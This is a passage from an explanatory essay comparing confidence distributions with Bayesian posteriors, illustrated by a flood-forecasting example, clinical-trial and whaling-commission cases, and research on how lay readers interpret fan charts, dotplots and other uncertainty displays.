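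At a public inquiry into the embankment, each side could pick the prior that suits it. A confidence distribution needs no prior, so it removes that dispute. The sides can still argue over the analyst's choice of model and method, and the four recipes compared earlier gave estimates of the same probability ranging from 1% to 11%. But those recipes can be ranked by their coverage, whereas simulation can't show which prior best represents knowing nothing.

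Statisticians who advise the International Whaling Commission have a divided audience, since its members include countries that hunt whales and countries that want whaling to stop. In the 1990s its Scientific Committee accepted the Bayesian estimate of bowhead whales mentioned earlier, which merged two independent priors for the same parameter. Schweder and Hjort (2016) recall in *Preface* that one of them had prepared very positive comments on the estimate before Robert Wolpert pointed out that it ran into the Borel paradox.

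The paradox also occurs in the flood example. Multiplying the hydrologist's prior by the river's confidence density gives a curve with a median of 13.4 years if both are plotted against the average wait, 15.0 if against its logarithm, and 17.0 if against floods per year. The two curves alone don't determine which scale is right.

Schweder and Hjort avoid this by converting each confidence distribution to a likelihood before combining it with other data. Multiplying likelihoods gives the same result on any scale. One confidence distribution can correspond to several likelihoods, so the conversion requires knowing how the data arose. Schweder and Hjort therefore advise publishing the model and sampling plan with the curve.

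The bowhead episode is evidence against one faulty way of merging priors, and most Bayesian analyses do nothing similar. In a more relevant later case, Hjort and colleagues studied whether Antarctic minke whales had been storing less energy over the years of a Japanese research programme, and presented their main findings as confidence curves to the same committee. This shows that such a committee can work with confidence curves, but not that the curves changed anyone's mind.

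Drug trials also have an audience with opposing interests. The statistician Ian Marschner calls confidence distributions for treatment effects "posteriors without priors", and *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024), a review of methods, also describes them as posterior-like. *Confidence Curves*, the documentation for a software package built on Marschner's equations, works through a real trial in which the treatment cut the odds of a poor outcome by about 20%. The confidence distribution gives 99.89% confidence that the treatment has some benefit and 99.1% that the benefit is large enough to matter clinically. The first figure is 1 minus the one-sided p-value of 0.0011. The second would need a separate test, which few trial reports include.

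The package's documentation recommends these figures for deciding whether to stop a trial early and suggests that, unlike Bayesian probabilities, they leave control of false positives intact. This control holds only if the stopping rule accounts for repeated looks at the data. If researchers check the data at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as their confidence in a benefit passes 97.5%, a useless treatment will appear beneficial about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single check. Leaving out the prior doesn't prevent this, so a trial that may stop early needs a confidence distribution built for its stopping rule.

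### The case for putting a prior in

Researchers usually have some prior knowledge. Efthimiou and colleagues used vague priors to keep their examples simple, but they warn readers not to copy them, because a vague prior discards information and does the most harm when new data are scarce. Forecasters often have little new data. If the hydrologist is right about the neighbouring rivers, a planner who reports 0.38 gives a worse forecast than one who reports 0.29, even if the method behind the 0.38 is well calibrated over all conceivable rivers.

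A confidence distribution can forecast a one-off event, such as the next flood on this river, because Neyman's repetitions can come from different problems. One-off events alone are therefore not a reason to choose Bayesian methods, though they are often cited as one. A forecaster has to use judgement when a question has no data or no agreed model, as with many questions about new technology or politics. Before anyone had recorded a wait on the river, for example, the hydrologist's prior would have given a 0.22 chance of a flood within five years, but no confidence distribution would have existed.

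A posterior obeys the ordinary rules of probability, so an analyst can use it to answer any further question. Hjort and Schweder consider this coherence an important virtue of Bayesian analysis. They concede that only some calculations with confidence distributions produce valid new confidence distributions, and that the software for them is far less developed than Bayesian software.

The stroke trial ELAN shows how useful coherence can be. It compared early and late treatment with anticoagulants, which prevent further strokes but can cause bleeding in the brain, and a doctor cares about both outcomes. Treating the two outcomes as independent, Efthimiou and colleagues calculated an 81% probability that early treatment lowers the risk of another stroke by at least half a percentage point without raising the risk of bleeding by half a point or more. When they weighed the outcomes against each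 other, early treatment was preferable with 95% probability if a bleed is as bad as a stroke, and with 87% probability if it is three times as bad. A separate confidence distribution for each risk would not be enough to justify either calculation.

They also showed how much a prior can matter. The posterior probability that early treatment raises the bleeding risk by at least half a percentage point was 2.4% with a vague prior, 7% with a prior reflecting clinicians' fear of early treatment, and 0.2% with an enthusiastic prior. Even someone who shares the clinicians' fear should be less worried after seeing the trial's results.

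Johnson (2020), in *Decision Making in Drug Development via Confidence Distributions*, argues for using confidence distributions in decision making, which is usually said to favour a Bayesian posterior because an expected loss is an average over a posterior. Companies often decide whether to start a large final trial by calculating its "probability of success", which is its power (the chance of a significant result given the true effect) averaged over a posterior for that effect. Johnson regards this average as merely a point estimate of the power and wants decision makers to see a confidence distribution for the power.

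Suppose an early trial puts the benefit two standard errors above zero, and the final trial will have four times as many patients. With a flat prior, the final trial's probability of success is 82%. But the confidence distribution gives 10% confidence that its power is below 30%. As with the flood forecast, the 82% figure is enough if the company must decide today and cares only about expected profit. Johnson's advice is worth following when the company could run another early trial first.

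### Robert's criticism

The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert sharply criticizes confidence distributions in *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (2019, first published in 2013), a response to a review by Xie and Singh. He describes them as "dual representations of frequentist confidence sets". He writes that they unsurprisingly yield intervals, because they are built from intervals, and that their tests only recover the usual p-values.

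He also argues that if a confidence distribution matches a posterior, it has an implicit prior, which the analyst should state and defend. If it matches no posterior, he considers it incoherent as a probability distribution. He adds that one problem can have many confidence distributions, with no complete way of ranking them, and that ignoring the likelihood wastes information.

Hjort and Schweder accept the first charge, that a confidence distribution is in essence a nested family of confidence regions and so not particularly novel. They think the novelty lies in treating it as a distribution on a par with a posterior, and in using it to combine different sources of information. They answer the complaint that the choice of confidence distribution is ad hoc by saying that choosing a prior without solid prior information is no less ad hoc. Moreover, in some models, including the one for the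 lidocaine trials, theory does identify a best confidence distribution.

Robert is right that the curve adds no information to the full set of intervals. But almost nobody publishes the full set, and a single interval does not answer the planner's question about the 20-year threshold. The curve is useful because it reports all the intervals together, which is a more modest claim than some enthusiasts make.

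His dilemma is harder to escape. The floods do have a matching prior, 1/θ, and a careful report could mention it. But the interval's coverage doesn't depend on anyone believing that prior, so the analyst need not defend it as a belief. The other half of the dilemma has real drawbacks, including the limits on further calculation that Hjort and Schweder concede and the high confidence in some false statements that came up in the satellite debate.

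### The argument over the FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials, and the medical journal *JAMA* ran three comments on it. Andrew Gelman, Erik van Zwet and Witold Więcek supported the guidance, as did Jack Lee, Frank Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter. Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd were much warier.

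Gelman (2026) describes the disagreement in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*. His group likes that the guidance presents a prior as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief. They want the prior to be stated clearly and readers to be able to judge its influence on the result. Evans and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods have been useful in some settings but fear the methods "can compromise evidentiary and integrity standards". They list three dangers: giving up the benefits of randomization, letting sponsors bring in their own priors, and relying on strong assumptions that can't always be verified.

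Gelman thinks they are wrong about randomization, which a Bayesian analysis uses to set up the likelihood. He grants that a prior adds assumptions and that a bad one can produce a bad posterior, but replies that priors rest on evidence too. Both sides want a Bayesian result published next to a conventional one. Gelman says the classical confidence interval "should be just fine" after a clean, large trial.

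A reader of Gelman's post raised a perhaps more practical worry, that a company picking its own prior has a conflict of interest, and thought the regulator should tell the company which prior to use. Gelman answered that companies already choose the data model and the effect size used to plan the trial, and that a justified prior is no different. This seems right, but protection against a biased prior then depends on how carefully the regulator examines the justification.

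According to Gelman's group, the guidance requires the usual limit on false positives only when the prior is noninformative, since such an analysis works much like a conventional one. In those trials, a confidence distribution could give nearly the same probabilities with no prior to review. When the prior is informative, the group argues that the false-positive rate is a poor guide because it is calculated by assuming that the treatment has no effect, which earlier evidence may already contradict. The two sides' real disagreement is about informative priors, and a confidence distribution from the new trial alone does not resolve it.

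### Is 90% confidence a 90% chance this time?

Readers will take "90% confidence" as a 90% chance that this particular interval contains the parameter, although textbooks say otherwise and Neyman would have rejected that reading. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, asks what number a statistician should give if the answer will be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains the parameter and 0 if not. For 90% intervals, always forecasting 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.09, while always forecasting 1 gives 0.10. No other fixed number does better than 0.9 under this or any other strictly proper scoring rule.

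That supports 0.9 as a fixed forecast but does not show that it is the best forecast once the data are in. Pawitan and colleagues give an example in which a fixed forecast isn't the best one. Two observations are each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is an unknown whole number. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger contains θ in 7 of 9 samples, or 78%. If the observations are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both are 3, the interval is the single number 3, and it is right only a third of the time.

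A relevant subset is a set of possible data for which the coverage shifts in a known direction, whatever the parameter. Ignoring one can cost money. Someone who sees 3 and 3 and sticks to 78% would pay 78p for a ticket worth £1 if θ is 3. An opponent could buy that ticket for 33p from better-informed gamblers, sell it on and pocket 45p whatever θ turns out to be. This kind of guaranteed loss, called a Dutch Book, requires a market with informed prices. If only two people were betting, the opponent would have to play repeatedly and would profit only in the long run.

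The flood example also has relevant subsets if the analyst picks the wrong statistic. The interval based only on the shortest wait, 3.3 to 195 years, has 90% coverage overall. But in this record the total is 25 times the shortest wait, and among samples with that ratio, intervals computed this way contain the true average 99.9% of the time. Among samples with five almost equal waits, they contain it only 18% of the time. The interval based on the total, 5.5 to 25.4 years, has 90% coverage in both groups.

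Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, confidence based on a sufficient statistic has no relevant subsets, and they conclude that it can then serve as a fair betting price for the observed interval. Where no single sufficient statistic exists, the analyst can often condition on a feature whose distribution does not depend on the parameter, such as the gap between the two whole numbers. Lee reaches a similar rule by scoring forecasts. In a puzzle about a lost submarine, two bubbles rise from random points along a 10-metre hull, and the stretch between them contains the central hatch half the time. When the bubbles are 2.5 metres apart, the chance is only a third. Forecasts that use the distance between the bubbles lower the average Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.12.

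So the planner may call the 90% a probability for this river, with two reservations. First, the betting argument assumes that everyone knows the data and the model and nothing else. A gambler who had also seen the regional records, and trusted the hydrologist's use of them, would put the chance of an average above 20 years at 21%. A planner who offered odds based on 11% would lose money to that gambler on average. Confidence is a reasonable basis for odds only among people who have no further information, or who have agreed not to use it.

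The second is that the argument holds for intervals whose endpoints come from the data, but not for every probability that can be read from the curve, as the satellite debate over fixed ranges showed. Pawitan and colleagues give a small example in which the confidence distribution assigns 90% to a guess at the whole-number part of a parameter, although the guess's success rate over repeated samples can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the true value.

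### Conditions that favour each

The confidence distribution and the posterior are usually close when the record is long, or when the only available prior is vague and gives good coverage, so the choice between them matters little. In other cases, the choice depends on the following conditions.

| Condition | Better choice | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers have opposing interests and no agreed prior | Confidence distribution | Argument; the whale case shows that it is workable |
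| The same method will serve many problems and must be right at the stated rate in each | Confidence distribution | Proof or simulation of its coverage |
| The record is short and there is solid outside evidence | Posterior, with the prior stated | Argument, and calculations like the one for the floods |
| There is no usable data or no agreed model | A judged probability | Argument |
| The decision combines several uncertain quantities | Posterior | Argument from coherence |
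| A parameter may sit at a boundary, or is a distance calculated from noisy coordinates | Confidence distribution built for that quantity | Simulation of its coverage |
| Clinicians want a direct probability of benefit | Posterior, or a confidence distribution if the prior would be vague | Limited evidence about readers |

Only the last row rests on evidence about readers, and that evidence is limited. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a study by Bray and others suggesting that clinicians who receive accurate explanations may find Bayesian probabilities and intervals more useful than p-values and confidence intervals. Efthimiou and colleagues did not test their own wording, and they call for a trial that would randomize clinicians and patients to different formats. Bray's study compared Bayesian results with conventional ones, not with confidence distributions, so it supports stating probabilities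 directly but doesn't show that readers need those probabilities to be based on a prior.

For a mixed audience, the planner can report both figures and explain why they differ: "The figure is 38% based on this river's own record, or 29% if the neighbouring rivers are a fair guide." Readers can then use the first figure if they distrust the hydrologist, or the second if they know the region.

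## Presenting the distribution to non-specialists

The planner must now show the distribution to the people who will vote on the embankment, most of whom have never studied statistics. Epidemiologists have recommended the confidence curve since the 1980s, usually drawn upside down and called the "p-value function". But no published experiment seems to have tested whether lay readers understand it, so the evidence comes from other displays of a distribution, mainly fan charts and dot plots.

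### Six displays of one distribution

The confidence distribution for the river's average wait has a median of 10.7 years, with 11% of the confidence above 20 years. Each display makes some of this information easy to find but can lead readers to make a particular mistake.

Readers who know the rule can find an interval at any level from a **confidence curve**, but others will probably take its height for a probability. The curve falls to zero at 10.7 years, which makes that value look impossible, and its height of 0.78 at 20 years looks like a 78% chance. Turning the curve upside down removes the zero at 10.7 years, but then the curve looks like a density.

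A **density** shows at a glance which values are plausible and which tail is longer. Probability is the area under the curve, which is hard to judge by eye, so readers tend to look at the peak instead. Here the peak is at 8.3 years, but it would no longer correspond to that value if the planner plotted floods per century.

A **cumulative curve** is the best of the six for thresholds. Its height at 20 years is 0.89, so 11% of the distribution lies above 20 years. The most plausible values are where the curve is steepest, which few people would guess, and someone used to charts of prices or temperatures may think the curve shows something rising over time.

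A **fan chart** uses shaded bands around a central line to show the distribution for each date in a series. Readers can see the expected path and how the uncertainty grows. One outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% fan, but readers may take its outer edge for the limit of what can happen. The 90% applies to each date separately, so the chance that the whole path stays inside is lower. A fan chart can't show the distribution for an average wait, which has no dates, but the planner could draw one for the number of floods by each future year.

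A **quantile dotplot** replaces the area under the density with stacked dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5%. Nine would lie below 10 years, nine between 10 and 20, and two above 20, so a reader can find the chance of exceeding 20 years by counting the dots above it. The display can't show probabilities smaller than one dot's share, and some readers may mistake the dots for past floods.

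A **short table of quantiles** gives exact numbers and fits in an email. Readers have to guess the shape of the distribution between the quantiles, and they may mistake the lowest and highest quantiles for the minimum and maximum possible outcomes.

### Testing six formats

*Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues published in July 2026, compared six chart formats using 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, central bank staff and financial journalists. Each chart showed an imaginary economy's past inflation and a forecast for three more periods. About 150 members of the public judged each format, with a bonus for correct answers.

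The formats were a bare line (a point forecast), a fan chart with 70% and 90% bands, a plain 99% range, a box-and-whisker plot, a dial like a speedometer, and a dot plot like the one the US Federal Reserve publishes. Each dot in a Fed-style plot is one forecaster's best guess, so the plot shows disagreement among forecasters and, unlike a quantile dotplot, gives no probabilities.

The table shows the study's regression estimates. All but the last column are for the public.

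| Format | Ease of understanding (1 to 7) | Found the most likely value | Said outcomes near the forecast were likelier | Read a probability correctly | Experts who read it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | 54% | none shown | none shown |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Plain range | 4.0 | 81% | 60% | 17% | 6% |
| Fed-style dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | 60% | none shown | none shown |
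| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 59% | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 65% | 42% | 65% |

People found the point forecast easiest to understand, but many misunderstood it. A point forecast contains no information about uncertainty, yet half of the public thought it showed little uncertainty, a mistake experts were much less likely to make. The other half correctly answered that they couldn't tell. More than three-quarters of the public also gave a specific probability when they saw a point forecast or a Fed-style dot plot, although neither shows probabilities.

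The extra detail about uncertainty in the other formats did not hide the main forecast. About four in five members of the public found the most likely value whichever chart they saw, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts did best overall. The speedometer scored slightly higher for accuracy with the public, but people disliked it, especially the experts. The fan chart also gave more information than the plain range, with two labelled bands instead of one, so "cannot tell" was often a reasonable answer to a probability question about the range. Even with the fan chart, half of the public could not read a probability correctly, so a report should state its most important probability in words.

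### What people imagine inside a range

Four in ten members of the public who saw the plain range did not say that outcomes near the forecast were more likely than those further away, even though the chart labelled its central line as the most likely path. Experts did no better with the range. The fan chart raised the share who gave the right answer to 68% among the public and 87% among experts.

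Assuming that confidence is spread evenly across an interval could change a decision about the embankment. Suppose a councillor sees only the 90% interval for the average wait, 5.5 to 25.4 years, and makes this mistake. The councillor would put about 29% of the confidence above the 20-year threshold, when the correct figure is 11%. Adding the 50% interval, 8.0 to 14.8 years, would bring the councillor's figure down to 15%, so reporting two nested intervals is much safer than reporting one.

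A chart can show nested intervals as bands of different shades. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people read such charts, suggests in a blog post about election forecasts that a few distinct shades may work better than a smooth fade, because people are poor at reading values from the lightness of a colour.

### Dots and cumulative curves in everyday decisions

Quantile dotplots are among the displays with the strongest experimental support. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which people remembered a distribution better and estimated probabilities more consistently with dotplots than with density plots. In other experiments, dotplots led to better decisions about risks than intervals, density plots or written descriptions. When people combined forecasts from several sources, both dotplots and density plots helped more than confidence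 intervals or point estimates.

One of these experiments, published by Fernandes and colleagues in 2018, asked people to decide when to leave for a bus. Cumulative curves did nearly as well as dotplots with 50 dots, and both did better than text. But the participants practised the same kind of decision many times, so cumulative curves may work less well for a councillor who sees one chart once.

The usual explanation for why dots work is that people understand counts more easily than percentages. Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which 79% of gynaecologists wrongly answered a question about a patient's chance of having breast cancer when the information was given as percentages. After they learned to convert percentages into counts, such as 1 woman in 100, 87% answered correctly. Because the improvement followed training, it doesn't show that counts alone would have had the same effect.

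In another experiment they describe, participants decided whether to spend money on salting roads before a possible freeze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the expected temperature. Many people who publish charts fear the opposite, that admitting uncertainty will make their work less credible.

Padilla and colleagues tested how people respond to doubts about a forecast that a distribution doesn't show. Participants saw a dotplot of the night's lowest temperature and had to decide how to use limited aid for alpaca farmers in Peru. Some were also told whether the forecaster's confidence was low, medium or high. People chose more cautiously when the forecaster's confidence was low, and also when the dots were more spread out, so they could use both kinds of information. The researchers recommend adding a statement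 about the quality of the model whenever possible.

### Leaving out the central estimate

Some designers leave the central estimate off a chart so that readers can't fixate on it. The only experiment Hullman knew of that had tested this for intervals was one she ran with Alex Kale and Matthew Kay. Participants played an imaginary game and decided whether to pay for something that would improve their chances of a prize. They saw the distribution of their score with and without the purchase, shown as quantile dotplots, densities, intervals or animations. Each type appeared with and without a mark at the mean.

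Dotplots gave the most accurate estimates of the chance that a purchase would raise a score. But when scores varied widely, intervals shown without a mean led to the least biased decisions.

Marking the mean made little difference overall. Many participants judged the benefit by the distance between the centres of the two distributions, even when they had to guess where the centres were. Padilla and colleagues advise against displays that let readers fixate on the mean, but removing the mark evidently doesn't stop people from looking for the mean.

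Leaving out the central estimate could mislead readers when the distribution is lopsided. A reader who sees only 5.5 to 25.4 years may take the midpoint, 15.5 years, as the best guess, although the median is 10.7. The planner can leave the median off the chart, where it might draw too much attention, but should print it next to the limits.

### What happens after a miss

In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues followed people through a forecast that went wrong. They describe 1,600 participants, but these are 1,598 results from 799 people, nearly all of the planned total. Each person took part twice, once with a point forecast and once with a fan chart. The experiment had four stages:

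1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an imaginary economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts. They predicted inflation for the next three years and gave a range for each year.
2. They saw the bank's new forecast as a line, a 70% fan or a 90% fan, and could revise their predictions.
3. They learned the first year's inflation, which missed the bank's forecast by a small or large amount in a random direction, and could revise again.
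4. They saw the bank's revised forecast, in the same format as before, and made their final predictions.

The bank's forecasts were the best possible for the simulated economy, so the misses were due to chance. Before seeing the bank's forecast, 65% of participants predicted final-year inflation within half a percentage point of the optimal figure. That share rose to 90% after the forecast, fell to 65% after the miss and recovered to 84% after the revision.

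The next table shows how the fan chart affected the average distance between participants' final-year predictions and the bank's, in percentage points of inflation. A negative number means that people who saw the fan made predictions closer to the bank's. A miss was "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's final-year forecast. The last column uses only each person's first run, before anyone had seen the other format.

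| Stage | Both runs | First run only |
|---|---|---|
| After the first forecast | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| After any miss | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| After the revised forecast | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.04 (borderline) |

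At first, people who saw a point forecast stayed 0.03 to 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than people who saw a fan chart, a difference that would hardly matter in practice. After the worst misses, fan charts had the advantage, and it was larger. The researchers call this an insurance policy, because a bank that has warned of possible errors loses less influence when one occurs.

They put the benefit at about five times the initial cost, but this compares the larger benefit from both runs with the larger cost from the first run alone. Using the first run for both gives a ratio of three. The benefit estimate of 0.25 also depends on comparing each person's two runs. Without that comparison, the full data give an estimate of about 0.15, the same as in the first run.

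The fan chart helped only after bad misses. It made no clear difference on average across all misses, or after the revised forecast. The researchers also measure the bank's credibility indirectly, by how closely people followed its forecasts. The experiment therefore supports using fan charts to protect against rare, damaging errors, but not to keep people closer to the forecast on average.

It also showed that people badly underestimate uncertainty. The instructions asked for ranges that would "almost certainly include the true value", yet between 65% and 75% of the ranges were narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which holds only the middle half of the values. If inflation followed a normal distribution, a 95% range would be almost three times as wide as the interquartile range. The payment rule may have contributed, because it rewarded narrow ranges that contained the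 true value.

After the first forecast, the 90% fan widened people's ranges by about 10% of the interquartile range, or 0.12 percentage points. The 70% fan had no clear effect. Both fans helped about equally after the worst misses, but across all unlucky misses only the 90% fan helped. Forecasters who can show only one band should therefore prefer a wide one, although even a wide band corrects only a small part of the overconfidence.

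### The Bank of England keeps its fans

The Bank of England had been publishing fan charts for decades when it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His 2024 report warned that the focus on a central forecast could lead the public to underestimate the "enormous uncertainty" around it. But he objected that fan charts had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and attracted little public attention. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he said they "should be eliminated". He recommended publishing alternative scenarios, which show how the economy might develop if a particular risk came true.

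The 2026 experiments show that many people can use a fan chart when they are shown one and paid for correct answers, but not that the public looks at the Bank's charts. The published results also don't compare fans with scenarios. The experimental fans were correct by construction, whereas a real bank has to estimate how wide its fan should be.

Bernanke's review did not address whether the Bank should adopt a Fed-style dot plot, but outside experts debated the question in their reactions to the review, which Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarize. A dot plot would be a poor substitute for a fan chart, since most members of the public in the experiment misread the dot plot they saw.

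The Bank of England has adopted scenarios without giving up its fan charts. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep fan charts "for now", while staff continued to study how best to communicate uncertainty. In April 2026, with the Iran war disrupting energy markets, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). By November it was again publishing a central projection with fan charts, along with two scenarios.

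In the fan charts of the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the darkest band should contain the outcome 30 times in 100 and the whole fan 90 times in 100. The Bank sets the width from its forecast errors since 2004, leaving out the pandemic. The fans no longer show whether the risks are greater on one side. They did in 2022, and Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Ramsden calling the skew "our way of quantifying that upside risk". The Bank now describes the balance of risks in words. In September, for example, it judged that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside".

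Readers cannot tell from those words how large the tilt is. The scenarios give some idea, but the Bank attaches no probabilities to them. The November projection for inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0%, compared with 5.5% in the adverse scenario and 3.6% in the one with weaker demand.

The Bank had reason to remove the skew because it came from the committee's judgement. The skew in the flood distribution comes from the data and the model, so the planner should leave it in the chart.

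### A model report

The councillors want to know when the next flood will come, so the report should use the predictive distribution for the next wait, which allows for both chance and the shortness of the record. It could read as follows:

> Judging by the last five waits between floods, there is about a 4 in 10 chance of a flood in the next five years. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the next flood comes within 1 year, an even chance that it comes within 7 years, and a 1 in 10 chance that it takes more than 29 years. The chart shows these chances as twenty dots stacked above a line marked in years from today. Eight dots are between 0 and 5 years, four between 5 and 10, and three between 10 and 15. Each five-year stretch from 15 to 35 has one dot, and the last dot is near 55. The caption reads, "Each dot is a 1 in 20 chance. There will be only one next flood." These figures assume that the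 river will behave as it did over the past 50 years, and they do not account for new building upstream, a changing climate or the records of nearby rivers.

The report begins with a probability because many readers will remember only one number. If it began with the 10-year average instead, people could easily take that as a prediction that the next flood is 10 years away. The opening sentence states the event and the deadline, so everyone can later check whether the flood came by then.

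"Judging by the last five waits" shows readers how little data there is, unlike "with 90% confidence". "Chance" is appropriate for a future event, subject to the reservations about confidence and probability in the previous section.

The exact figure is 38%, but "about 4 in 10" avoids overstating the precision. Ranking the five waits without assuming an exponential model gave 33%, and adding the hydrologist's evidence gave 29%, so the second digit means little. The rounded figure also matches the chart, where eight of the 20 dots fall within five years.

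The second sentence gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles without using the word "percentile". It uses "an even chance" instead of "most likely" because the density in this model is highest at zero, so the most likely time for the next flood is always the present. Saying that the wait may be "more than 29 years" shows that 29 is not a maximum. If no flood comes for 30 years, the planner can point out that the report gave a 1 in 10 chance of this.

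Including the middle number also reduces the error readers make when they assume the probability is spread evenly. If they knew only the 1-year and 29-year figures, they would estimate a 21% chance of a flood within five years. If they also knew the 7-year figure and spread the probability evenly on each side of it, they would estimate 37%, close to the correct 38%.

Dots suit this chart because councillors can answer their own questions by counting. Each column covers five years, so the answer to the main question is in the first column. The chart has no median line because one would draw attention away from the spread. The axis extends to the last dot to show that a very long wait is possible. The caption keeps readers from mistaking the dots for 20 separate floods. Specialists who want other intervals can use the cumulative and confidence curves in an appendix.

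The last sentence names specific things that could make the forecast wrong. "Subject to model uncertainty" would be shorter, but it would give councillors nothing to ask about. A councillor who knows of a housing estate planned upstream can see that the forecast doesn't account for it, and can ask the hydrologist how much sooner the next flood might come.
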